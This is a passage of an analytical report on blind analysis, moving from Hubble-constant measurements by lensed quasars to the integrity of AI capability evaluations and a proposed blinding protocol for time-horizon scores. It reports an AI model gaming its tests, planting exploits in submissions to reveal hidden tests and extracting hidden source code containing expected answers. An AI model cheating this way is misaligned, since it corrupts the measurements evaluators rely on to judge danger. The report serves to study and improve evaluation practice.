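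*H0LiCOW XIII. A 2.4% measurement of H0 from lensed quasars* (Wong, Suyu and colleagues, 2019) combined six such lenses. The H0LiCOW collaboration had analysed all but the first of them blind. Its software subtracted the median from each result before displaying it. If a fit put H0 between 70 and 76 with a median of 73, the plot ran from −3 to +3. The analysts could see how precise the result was, and whether H0 rose or fell with some property of the lens galaxy, but not the value of H0. The software also had to subtract the median from the distances, because anyone who knew D_Δt could calculate H0.

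This blind had no key or secret number, so it relied on the analysts' self-control, as did hiding the parameter values in DES. The collaboration also committed to publishing whatever it found, a rule the Hyper Suprime-Cam team later adopted for cosmic shear.

The six lenses gave an H0 of 73.3 (+1.7/−1.8), an error of 2.4%. This was 3.1 sigma above Planck and close to the SH0ES value, though the two methods shared no data. The two results combined disagreed with Planck by 5.3 sigma. The lenses also agreed with one another, which Wong and colleagues took as a sign that they had not underestimated their errors. Blinding made it very unlikely that they had steered their result towards the SH0ES value.

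### The assumption behind the 2% error

The weak point was the model of the lens galaxy. Let κ be the galaxy's mass density at each point on the sky, in units of the density needed to produce multiple images. Lensing cannot distinguish κ from

κ_λ = λκ + (1 − λ)

for any number λ close to 1. This amounts to scaling down the galaxy and adding a uniform sheet of mass. The quasar's true position and size change by the factor λ as well, but nobody can observe those directly. The images stay in the same places with the same relative brightnesses. Only Δτ changes, by the factor λ, and the inferred H0 changes by the same factor. With a λ of 0.92, a result of 73.3 becomes 67.4, so an 8% error in λ would account for the whole difference between H0LiCOW and Planck.

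A broad core of dark matter, extending well beyond the images, would have nearly the same effect as an infinite sheet of mass, which no real galaxy contains. H0LiCOW avoided the problem by assuming a shape for the mass profile. It used either a power law, in which the density falls by a fixed proportion each time the distance from the centre doubles, or the galaxy's stars plus a standard halo of dark matter. Both shapes describe nearby elliptical galaxies well and gave consistent values of H0, but their agreement could not show whether real galaxies depart from both.

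Comparing the lenses with one another couldn't reveal such an error either. If λ were 0.92 in every lens galaxy, all six values of H0 would be about 9% too high but still agree. Similarly, the false redshifts in KV450 left the data consistent because the error was common to all bins. Sonnenfeld in 2018 and Kochanek in 2020 had argued that, for this reason, the uncertainties on individual lenses were too small.

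In *TDCOSMO IV*, Birrer, Shajib and colleagues (2020) stopped assuming a shape, let λ vary in the fit and constrained it using only the motions of stars in the lens galaxies. They worked as TDCOSMO, a new collaboration formed by members of H0LiCOW and three related projects, and their sample contained seven lenses, six of them from H0LiCOW. More mass near the centre makes the stars move faster, and the square of their typical speed is proportional to λ. To know λ to 3%, astronomers must know the speed to 1.5%, which is less than 4 km/s for stars moving at 250 km/s. For most of the galaxies, the team had only a single average speed, measured less precisely than that.

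For the seven lenses, the error on H0 grew from 2% to 8%, and the result became 74.5 (+5.6/−6.1). The central value hardly changed, but its difference from the Planck value fell from about 4 sigma to 1.2 sigma. H0LiCOW's blinding had worked, and its result still follows from its assumptions. But the team had not hidden the mass profile or varied it widely enough, and the uncertainty in that profile was several times larger than the rest of the error.

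The team then added 33 lens galaxies from another survey, SLACS. These have no measured time delays, but their images and stellar speeds help to determine λ if they resemble the TDCOSMO galaxies. The combined H0 was 67.4 (+4.1/−3.2), the same central value as Planck's. The team did not aim for this value, since it had made its choices without seeing H0 and had frozen all but one section of the paper's text before unblinding.

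But the agreement was partly accidental. The SLACS speeds came from noisy spectra, and astronomers later realised the quoted uncertainties were too small. The TDCOSMO team published both values and later replaced the spectra, despite the match with Planck.

### Getting the precision back

*TDCOSMO 2025* (2025) reports an analysis of eight lenses with better spectra, and Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to eleven lenses in *TDCOSMO 2026*. The table shows the method's results, starting with the first precise one. The last column is the difference from Planck divided by the combined error, using each result's lower error bar.

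| Analysis | Lenses with delays | Mass profile | H0 | Error | Sigma above Planck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0LiCOW (2019) | 6 | Assumed | 73.3 +1.7 −1.8 | 2.4% | 3.2 |
| TDCOSMO, first result (2020) | 7 | Assumed | 74.2 ± 1.6 | 2.2% | 4.1 |
| TDCOSMO IV (2020) | 7 | Free | 74.5 +5.6 −6.1 | 7.9% | 1.2 |
| TDCOSMO IV with SLACS (2020) | 7 | Free | 67.4 +4.1 −3.2 | 5% | 0.0 |
| TDCOSMO 2025 | 8 | Free | 71.6 +3.9 −3.3 | 5.0% | 1.3 |
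| TDCOSMO 2026 | 11 | Free | 71.1 +2.4 −2.3 | 3.3% | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement in 2026 came from better measurements of stellar motions. The 2025 analysis had speeds at several distances from the centre for only one lens galaxy. In 2026 the team had 227 measurements across nine galaxies, six of which the Webb telescope had observed. Speeds at several distances help because a single average speed also depends on whether the stars move mainly towards and away from the centre or around it, and this effect can look like a change in λ.

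The new data put the average λ at 0.94 ± 0.05, slightly below the power-law value of 1. This difference accounts for most of the change since 2020. If the team fixes λ at 1 and drops its outside information on Omega_m, H0 is about 75.5, which agrees with the first TDCOSMO result. Adding SLACS and a further set of lenses without delays raises λ to 0.99 but leaves H0 almost unchanged, at 71.3. Similar additions lowered H0 by 7.1 in 2020 and raised it by 2.7 in 2025, so lenses with and without delays now agree much better.

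The data also show for the first time that λ varies among lens galaxies, by about 9%. With eleven lenses, this variation alone leaves the average uncertain by nearly 3%, however well the team measures each galaxy.

Before unblinding, the collaboration agreed on its main analysis, five reviewers read the paper, and two others checked the code. It unblinded on 23 September 2026 and published the results unchanged. Birrer and colleagues also changed one analysis choice at a time, which shifted H0 by −0.2 to +0.7 of the error bar, mostly upward. The largest shift, about 1.6 km/s per megaparsec, came from a different assumption about the directions in which stars move.

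The main analysis therefore lies near the low end of the range, closer to Planck. The team chose this analysis before unblinding, so its position is unlikely to reflect a preference for a particular result. But the variations don't measure the full systematic error, because they all use the same data and the team considers some of them physically implausible.

The team also used some outside information without blinding it. It took its constraint on Omega_m from the recalibrated DES supernovae, and using DESI's distances instead raises H0 by 0.6. It estimated the effect of matter along the line of sight from a simulation that assumes LambdaCDM, the model in dispute, though it expects this assumption to make little difference.

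The final value is 1.6 sigma above Planck and 0.9 sigma below the community combination, so it is compatible with both.

### What galaxy surveys can say about H0

DESI blinded its measurement of the expansion history by altering redshifts, but that measurement alone does not give H0. It compares distances with the sound horizon, the characteristic separation between galaxies, and so determines only the product of H0 and that length. To get H0, the DESI team must work out the length using either Planck's data or the density of ordinary matter inferred from the light elements that formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang. The blinding does not cover that outside information.

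Planck's value for the sound horizon is 147.05 megaparsecs. Birrer and colleagues instead inferred it by combining their lenses with DESI's distances, and found 140.7 ± 4.3 megaparsecs, which is 1.5 sigma shorter. If the product of H0 and the sound horizon stays fixed, the shorter value raises H0 by 4.5%, for example from 69.0 to 72.1. New physics in the early universe, such as an extra form of dark energy or additional fast-moving particles, could shorten the sound horizon. A blind DESI measurement with a low H0 is therefore good evidence about the expansion history, but its H0 still depends on the standard account of the early universe.

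The joint fit in the DES six-year analysis gives an H0 of 68.3. That fit includes CMB data, so it is not independent evidence for the lower value. Without such additional data, the DES lensing and clustering data constrain H0 only weakly, as the error of 4.9 in the reanalysis by D'Amico and colleagues shows.

A different equation of state for dark energy, w, would change the H0 that Planck's data imply, but galaxy surveys limit this way of resolving the dispute. When Birrer and colleagues let w vary and fitted their lenses together with Planck, they found a w of −1.33 and an H0 of 78.0, higher than either the lenses or the distance ladder had given. They treat this w as a symptom of the disagreement, not as a measurement. Fitting the lenses with DESI's distances and the DES supernovae instead gave a w of −0.91 ± 0.04 and an H0 of 71.6. The distances therefore favour a change in w in the opposite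 direction from the one that would raise Planck's H0.

### The tension without the distance ladder

The companion letter, *TDCOSMO 2026* (Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the tension survives without the ladder. The strongest test uses no part of the ladder and combines the lenses with two other methods. One measures distances geometrically, from the motions of clouds of water vapour that orbit black holes and emit microwaves. The other uses the ages of old star clusters. The combined result differs from Planck's by 2.7 sigma. Another combination, which leaves out every measurement that relies on supernovae, differs by 3.7 sigma.

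An unknown fault in the supernova ladder is therefore unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. But the combinations are less protected from bias than the lens result, because the other measurements were already public and the team knew which were high and which were low when it decided what to combine. It included only those with errors of 5% or less. That limit is reasonable, but the result depends on it.

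The team expects to reach an error of 1.5% with Webb observations it has already secured, which will raise the number of lens systems with detailed maps of stellar speeds from 6 to 18. A result of 73.5 would then be 5 sigma above Planck without using the distance ladder. If the result stayed at 71.1, it would agree well with neither Planck nor the community combination, since it would be 3.1 sigma above the first and 1.8 sigma below the second.

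## Analysis choices made after seeing results in AI evaluations

The TDCOSMO team agreed on its main analysis before it saw its value for the Hubble constant. Teams that test AI models usually see the scores as soon as the runs finish, while choices that affect the scores are still open. They may still have to decide which runs count, which curve to fit and which software to put around the model. In 2026, such choices moved some published results by far more than any change after unblinding has moved S8.

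### Fitting a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is best known for its time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works on them, and models are often several times faster than people.

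According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For other tasks, an expert estimates the time. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to this:

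p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The program finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 70% of three-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so it provides little evidence of where a strong model begins to fail. The easy tasks therefore strongly influence the slope, and through it the horizon.

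When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. The logistic curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless ones make the fitted slope shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

### The correction of March 2026

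Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also subtracted β² from the quantity it maximised. This penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models. When METR removed the penalty, which it called a mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less.

METR had used one published method for every model, so nobody had chosen the curve to suit Opus 4.6. But METR made the correction after the values were public, when anyone could see which way it would move them. METR then looked for other choices that might matter and published how they affected the result for Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time.

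| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Noise in the estimates of task length matters because the longest estimates tend to be too long. METR considers its adjustment very uncertain and cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. The private-only result depends largely on five public tasks from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result, but says that using only private tasks would have been a reasonable choice.

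Most of the alternatives give estimates within METR's confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. Nearly all of the alternatives lower the horizon, but other defensible choices raise it. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, notes in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that METR's human times leave out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%.

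An evaluator can choose between such methods without looking at the horizons they produce. METR's post compared curves by how well they predicted results on each family of similar tasks when that family was left out of the fit. A version with one slope for all models predicted best. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also judged his estimates by cross-validation. He dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian already had the results of 26 models, but choosing by predictive accuracy does not push the estimates towards long or short horizons.

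The choice of tasks is harder to settle in this way. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR (2026) reports that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the new suite, and that the rest are estimates.

The trend is more robust than the individual values. A choice that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, and ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation he tried. He could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut in the horizon equals about six weeks of progress. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the original paper's main authors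 still believed in its core results but thought that many readers overstated the precision of the measurements.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

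The horizon depended on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 57% if the team discards them and 70% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures assumes the model would have failed without cheating. Discarding them assumes it would have succeeded as often as in its honest runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes treats finding an exploit as part of the model's ability. A company that wants working code would reject that choice, but someone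 worried about a model breaking out of a test environment might accept it.

Differences of this size can have a large effect on the horizon because the curve is shallow. With a β of 0.6, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of 45%, 71% and 84% on 16-hour tasks. So a model that succeeds about twice as often on these tasks appears to have a horizon 24 times as long. At one doubling every four months, that is about 18 months of progress. The largest estimate is also nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. The scoring rule also determines Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model.

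METR had fixed part of its analysis beforehand. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, and it had warned on its website since May that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Applying the standard method unchanged would have produced 11.3 hours. METR published that number with the other two and said it considered none of them robust. It had no rule for a model that cheated so often that the result depended on how cheating was counted.

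Even with a rule about cheating, people have to decide which runs it applies to. According to METR, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs after the results are in, and several people then review those runs and decide which to re-score. METR describes no step that hides the model's name or its emerging score from the reviewers. Most cheating may be obvious, but a reviewer judging a borderline run on one of the few long tasks could know which decision would bring the horizon closer to the trend.

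METR did use the long-term trend in AI capabilities, along with other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, in its overall judgement that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. In the terms of Muir and colleagues, it treated earlier results as a prior, which is sensible when a safety decision cannot wait for a better test. But because the judgement relies on the trend, it cannot also be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

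### Two harnesses for one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation runs it with a harness, software that passes the game state to the model and the model's moves back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the company had been "puzzled" by its model Sol's low scores, because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI built its own harness, which kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

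OpenAI looked for a fault because the result was lower than it expected, as the analyst with four coding mistakes did in her search for a higher S8. The fault may still be real, since losing its earlier reasoning at every move handicaps a model in a way that many users would not. But a company has less reason to look for settings that raise its model's score when that score is already high.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses longer conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI's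 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so it is the better basis for comparing models. The Provider Adapter comes closer to what a customer can achieve with OpenAI's own tools. The ARC Prize Foundation published and labelled both scores on launch day, so it did not select one after seeing the results. However, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still much higher but misses more than a third of the available score.

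### Broken tasks in public benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that a model's solution has to pass. The scoring rule was fixed and public, so anyone could compute a score without making a judgement. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Another OpenAI audit in 2026 found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind.

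By then companies had been publishing scores on these benchmarks for months or years. OpenAI reasonably began with the problems that models often failed, since a test that rejects correct solutions will produce repeated failures. But an audit of failures is unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, and if a team removes only the broken tasks found in such an audit, scores can only go up. To avoid this bias, the team could also audit a random sample of the problems that models solve, and publish scores for both the old and the corrected sets.

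### What existing safeguards hide, and from whom

Many evaluators keep their test questions private. About 85% of the tasks in METR's suite are unpublished, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on a set that it does not release. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, but it doesn't hide the results from the analyst. A model can also sometimes get at the hidden material during the test, as Sol did.

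METR comes closer to blinding by dividing its tasks. It chooses the agent software and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs the model on a larger, separate test set. This split, which some particle physicists also use, hides the test-set score from the people who choose the software, but only until the runs finish. METR then checks for cheating and for whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text it processes. If METR decided that the budget was too small, it would run the model again with a larger one, which is more likely to raise the score than to lower it.

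Automatic scoring removes another source of discretion, but METR has started to use tasks that need human judgement. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs judged none of them useful. Such scores can depend on whether the researchers know that an AI wrote the design, which does not matter when a program checks the answer.

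Preregistration is unusual in AI evaluation, but Hong and colleagues preregistered a randomised trial, published in February 2026, that tested whether access to AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices carry out tasks in a biology laboratory. The trial was also investigator-blinded, which in medicine usually means that the researchers do not know which participants received the treatment. The registered main outcome, the share of novices who completed the whole series of tasks, did not differ significantly between the groups. Hong and colleagues also estimated a modest benefit by pooling the individual tasks, and readers could see from the registered plan that this analysis was added afterwards.

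Blinding the judges does not prevent selective reporting. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so they cannot favour a company they like. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would typically be about two standard errors too high by chance, even if every vote was honest and blind.

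METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate that it "can stand behind". It says gaps in its record reflect limited capacity, and nothing suggests that it withholds results it dislikes. But METR decides whether it can stand behind an estimate after seeing it, whereas the Hyper Suprime-Cam team promised to publish whatever it found.

External evaluators protect against a developer's wish for a particular result, but the developer may control what they publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal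 oversight.

The terms were clearer in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check which ones METR considered or why it preferred one to another.

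## How a blind AI evaluation would work and where it would fail

Like S8, a time horizon is a number that a program fits to many separate results, so a team could work on those results without seeing the fitted number. Physicists have urged other fields to adopt blind analysis, and AI researchers have tried parts of it.

### What researchers have already tried

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a Nobel-winning physicist, argued in *Nature* for wider use of blind analysis. They saw two obstacles. Someone has to find a way to alter each kind of data that still lets analysts do their work, and investigators need a reason to adopt a method that may deprive them of a result they want. They also wanted researchers to measure how well blinding and preregistration work. mathbabe's blog post *Debiasing techniques in science* (2015) questioned how a blind would fit into data science,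 where analysts usually explore their data first and build their account from what they see.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) tests a related method in machine learning, in which researchers register their plan in two parts. Before training a model, they state the question, the outcome to predict, the data and the measure of success. Before touching the test data, they describe the finished model and declare any change to the first part. The measure of success can decide the conclusion. A model can be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a social media post will get at least ten re-posts, since few posts do, but explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts.

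Six doctoral students tried the method by predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. They first received training data with the outcome columns shuffled. This was a small blind, because they could see how many answers were missing but not which habits were associated with depression. One student registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common value was better, and kept to the average because of the plan, though a blind would have allowed the change. When interviewers asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described steps that would have reused the test data.

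Several AI evaluations from 2026 settle more in advance, or hide more, than this. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a test of three leading models. The team locked its predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts before generating any data. Criteria in ordinary language are easy to reword afterwards, so locking them matters more here than in physics. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), the team registered three blind comparisons of generative models and examined no result until all the votes were in. It had decided in advance to leave out ties. Counting each tie as half a win would have lowered the main model's win rate from 65% to 60.5%.

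The AI evaluation closest to a blind analysis is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). The team specified its statistics in advance and hid the names of the AI systems from the experts who judged the answers and from the analysts throughout the analysis. An analyst could therefore see that one system beat another without knowing which systems they were. This works for comparisons but not for measuring a single model, because the evaluator already knows which model the results belong to.

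Google DeepMind and its partners use "double-blind" in a different sense. *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that keeps test questions secret from a model's developer. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the software also protects the developer's confidential material from the evaluators. Keeping the questions secret guards against training on them, but analysts can still see the scores.

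### A secret factor on the human clock

The following protocol is original to this report and has not been tested. It hides a model's time horizon by multiplying the human time for every task by a secret factor, f.

METR's curve depends on the task time t and the horizon h only through the ratio t/h. If the blind-setter multiplies every t by f, the fitted horizon becomes f · h, the slope β stays the same, and the curve fits exactly as well because it predicts the same success rate on every task. The shift that DES applied to its data vector only approximated the effect of changing the cosmological parameters, because the predictions are not linear in those parameters.

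The penalty that METR removed in March would not have interfered with the blinding. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it depended only on β, which the factor does not change. The penalty is still in the program, but its weight is too small to have a practical effect. A rule stated in hours would need adjusting. If the team capped task times at 8 hours, as METR did in one variant, the blind-setter would also have to multiply the cap by f.

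Suppose the blind-setter draws f at random between 1/4 and 4. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 4 equals eight months of progress, which is enough to make a model on the trend look well behind or well ahead of it.

The analysts must not see the altered times, because public information would reveal the factor. METR publishes its raw data, so anyone could divide an altered time by the original. Replacing the names of the tasks with random codes would not be enough:

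- In the original method, every RE-Bench task has a time of exactly 8 hours, so a cluster of tasks at exactly 4 hours would suggest a factor of 0.5.
- The range in which Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes would run from 1 to 15 minutes instead of 2 to 30.
- Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR has published as 12 hours, would come out at 6.

Analysts could also estimate the model's horizon from the share of tasks it solves, because results from earlier models show roughly how the two correspond. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond accuracy.

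The blind-setter therefore keeps both the times and the outcomes. The analysts use a program that shows them the altered horizon, the ratios between horizons, and how far the results depart from the fitted curve. It lists the tasks in order of length but hides the lengths. In effect, this adds a secret offset to the final answer, a method Muir and colleagues consider weak because anyone who holds the data can run the fit without the offset. The blinding therefore depends on keeping the data from everyone who makes analysis choices.

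| Role | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up staff | Every run on the development tasks | Runs on the test tasks |
| Run reviewers | Suspicious runs from several models, under random codes | Model names, totals, horizons |
| Analysts | Altered horizons, their ratios, quality of fit | The factor, task times, success counts |
| Blind-setter | Everything | Takes no part in the choices |

### Settling the rules on older models

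Before the new model arrives, the team uses models whose horizons are already public to set its rules. It decides which tasks to exclude, how to score cheating, how many attempts each task gets, and above what horizon it will report only a lower bound. METR makes six attempts per task. Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have done so in about 60%. Further attempts therefore add little information, and the rules should prevent the team from running more when the first result looks odd.

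The team also chooses null tests and checks that older models pass them. One test compares the horizon from all tasks with the horizon from the private tasks alone. METR found that the two differ by 5–10% for most models, so the team might set a limit of 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 would have failed, because its horizon drops by 40% without the public tasks. With a factor of 0.5, the analysts would have seen horizons of about 6 hours with the public tasks and 3 hours 36 minutes without them, which is the same 40% drop. They would have known that something was unusual about the public tasks and that removing them would shorten the horizon, but not whether this moved the model towards the trend or away from it.

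Another null test checks whether the reviewers are consistent. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, the audits checked whether the rater decided repeated comparisons the same way and whether the choices drifted with presentation order. A time-horizon team could give its reviewers some runs twice.

When the tests pass, the blind-setter reveals f and the team divides the altered horizon by it. STAR, a nuclear physics collaboration at Brookhaven, adds a useful review after unblinding, which confirms that the analysts produced their results with the frozen code (*Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data*, 2019). The team would also promise beforehand to publish whatever it finds.

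### The protocol applied to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show what a blind of this kind can hide. The table gives the values analysts would have seen with a single factor of 0.5 and with a separate factor for each way of scoring the cheating runs (3, 0.4 and 0.25).

| Cheating runs | True horizon (hours) | One factor of 0.5 | Separate factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5.7 | 34 |
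| Discard | 71 | 35.5 | 28 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Over 135 | Over 68 |

A single factor hides whether Sol is ahead of Opus 4.6, but it doesn't change the ratios between the horizons. The second horizon is still 6 times the first, and the third is at least 24 times the first, so an analyst who wanted a high result would know which rule to argue for.

With separate factors, the first blinded value is higher than the second, although the true first value is far lower than the true second. The third blinded value is at least twice the first, while the true ratio is at least 24, so the analysts can't tell how much the scoring rule matters. They can still guess the direction, since counting a cheating run as a success will almost always give a longer horizon than counting it as a failure. In cosmology, by contrast, an analyst usually can't tell in advance whether a new scale cut will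 raise S8. Because analysts can guess the direction in an AI evaluation, whichever factors are used, the team has to settle how it treats cheating on earlier models, as METR had done.

The factor also can't hide an extreme result. If the analysts see a horizon of over 135 hours and know that f is at most 4, the true value must be more than about 34 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite. The error bars would also give clues. If f were 0.5, METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for the second row would become 6.5 to 5,700, and the analysts could still infer from its width that the model is near or beyond the end of the suite. They need to know this to judge the measurement, so the blind should not hide it.

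### People who have to read the runs

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) quotes a warning that perhaps no blind technique can work when people inspect events one by one to decide which to keep. Checking an AI evaluation for cheating involves the same kind of inspection. Whatever the blinding program hides, a reviewer who reads one success after another on hard tasks will know that the model is strong.

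Dividing the runs among several people reduces the problem. If ten reviewers shared every run on METR's 31 longest tasks, with six attempts per task, each would read about 19 runs, and the success rate in those runs would have an error of about 11 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, an increase in the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 61% corresponds to a horizon of about 34 hours instead of 16. A reviewer therefore could not estimate the horizon to better than a factor of two from these runs, and would learn even less from reading only the suspicious ones.

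Medical evaluations show how to hide which model produced a run. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), evaluators read transcripts under random codes and in random order, without knowing the hypothesis or that the transcripts came in pairs. But a reviewer who has worked with a model may recognise its style. The study of clinical AI tools made its comparison of answers that included citations a secondary analysis because the choice and style of sources could reveal the vendor.

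Reviewers can also set their criteria before they read a model's output. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own criteria before they saw the model's answer, and marked the answer before they saw the automatic score. Reviewers of time-horizon runs could write down what would count as cheating on each task before reading a run. This would help with borderline cases, though they could not foresee every exploit.

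Setting up a model poses a similar problem, because staff have to see it fail to find out whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it. METR has separate development tasks, which let staff do this without seeing the test runs. STAR lets a few calibration experts see unblinded data if they take no part in any blind physics analysis. Similarly, set-up staff could see unblinded runs if they took no part in the blind analysis of the evaluation.

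Some faults will appear only on the long test tasks. The team can prepare for the predictable ones by setting rules in advance, such as raising the token budget for every task if more than 5% of runs reach the limit, whether or not those runs succeeded. An unforeseen fault would remain and make the measured horizon too low. In a test for dangerous capabilities, that could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

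The team should therefore remain free to improve the set-up after unblinding, as long as it also publishes the blind result. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* describes a group that published its first blind measurement even though it had since improved the analysis, and published the improvements later. The blind-setter should also warn the developer at once if the true horizon passes an agreed danger level, much as an independent committee can stop a clinical trial while the investigators are still blind.

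### Commercial motives and models that recognise tests

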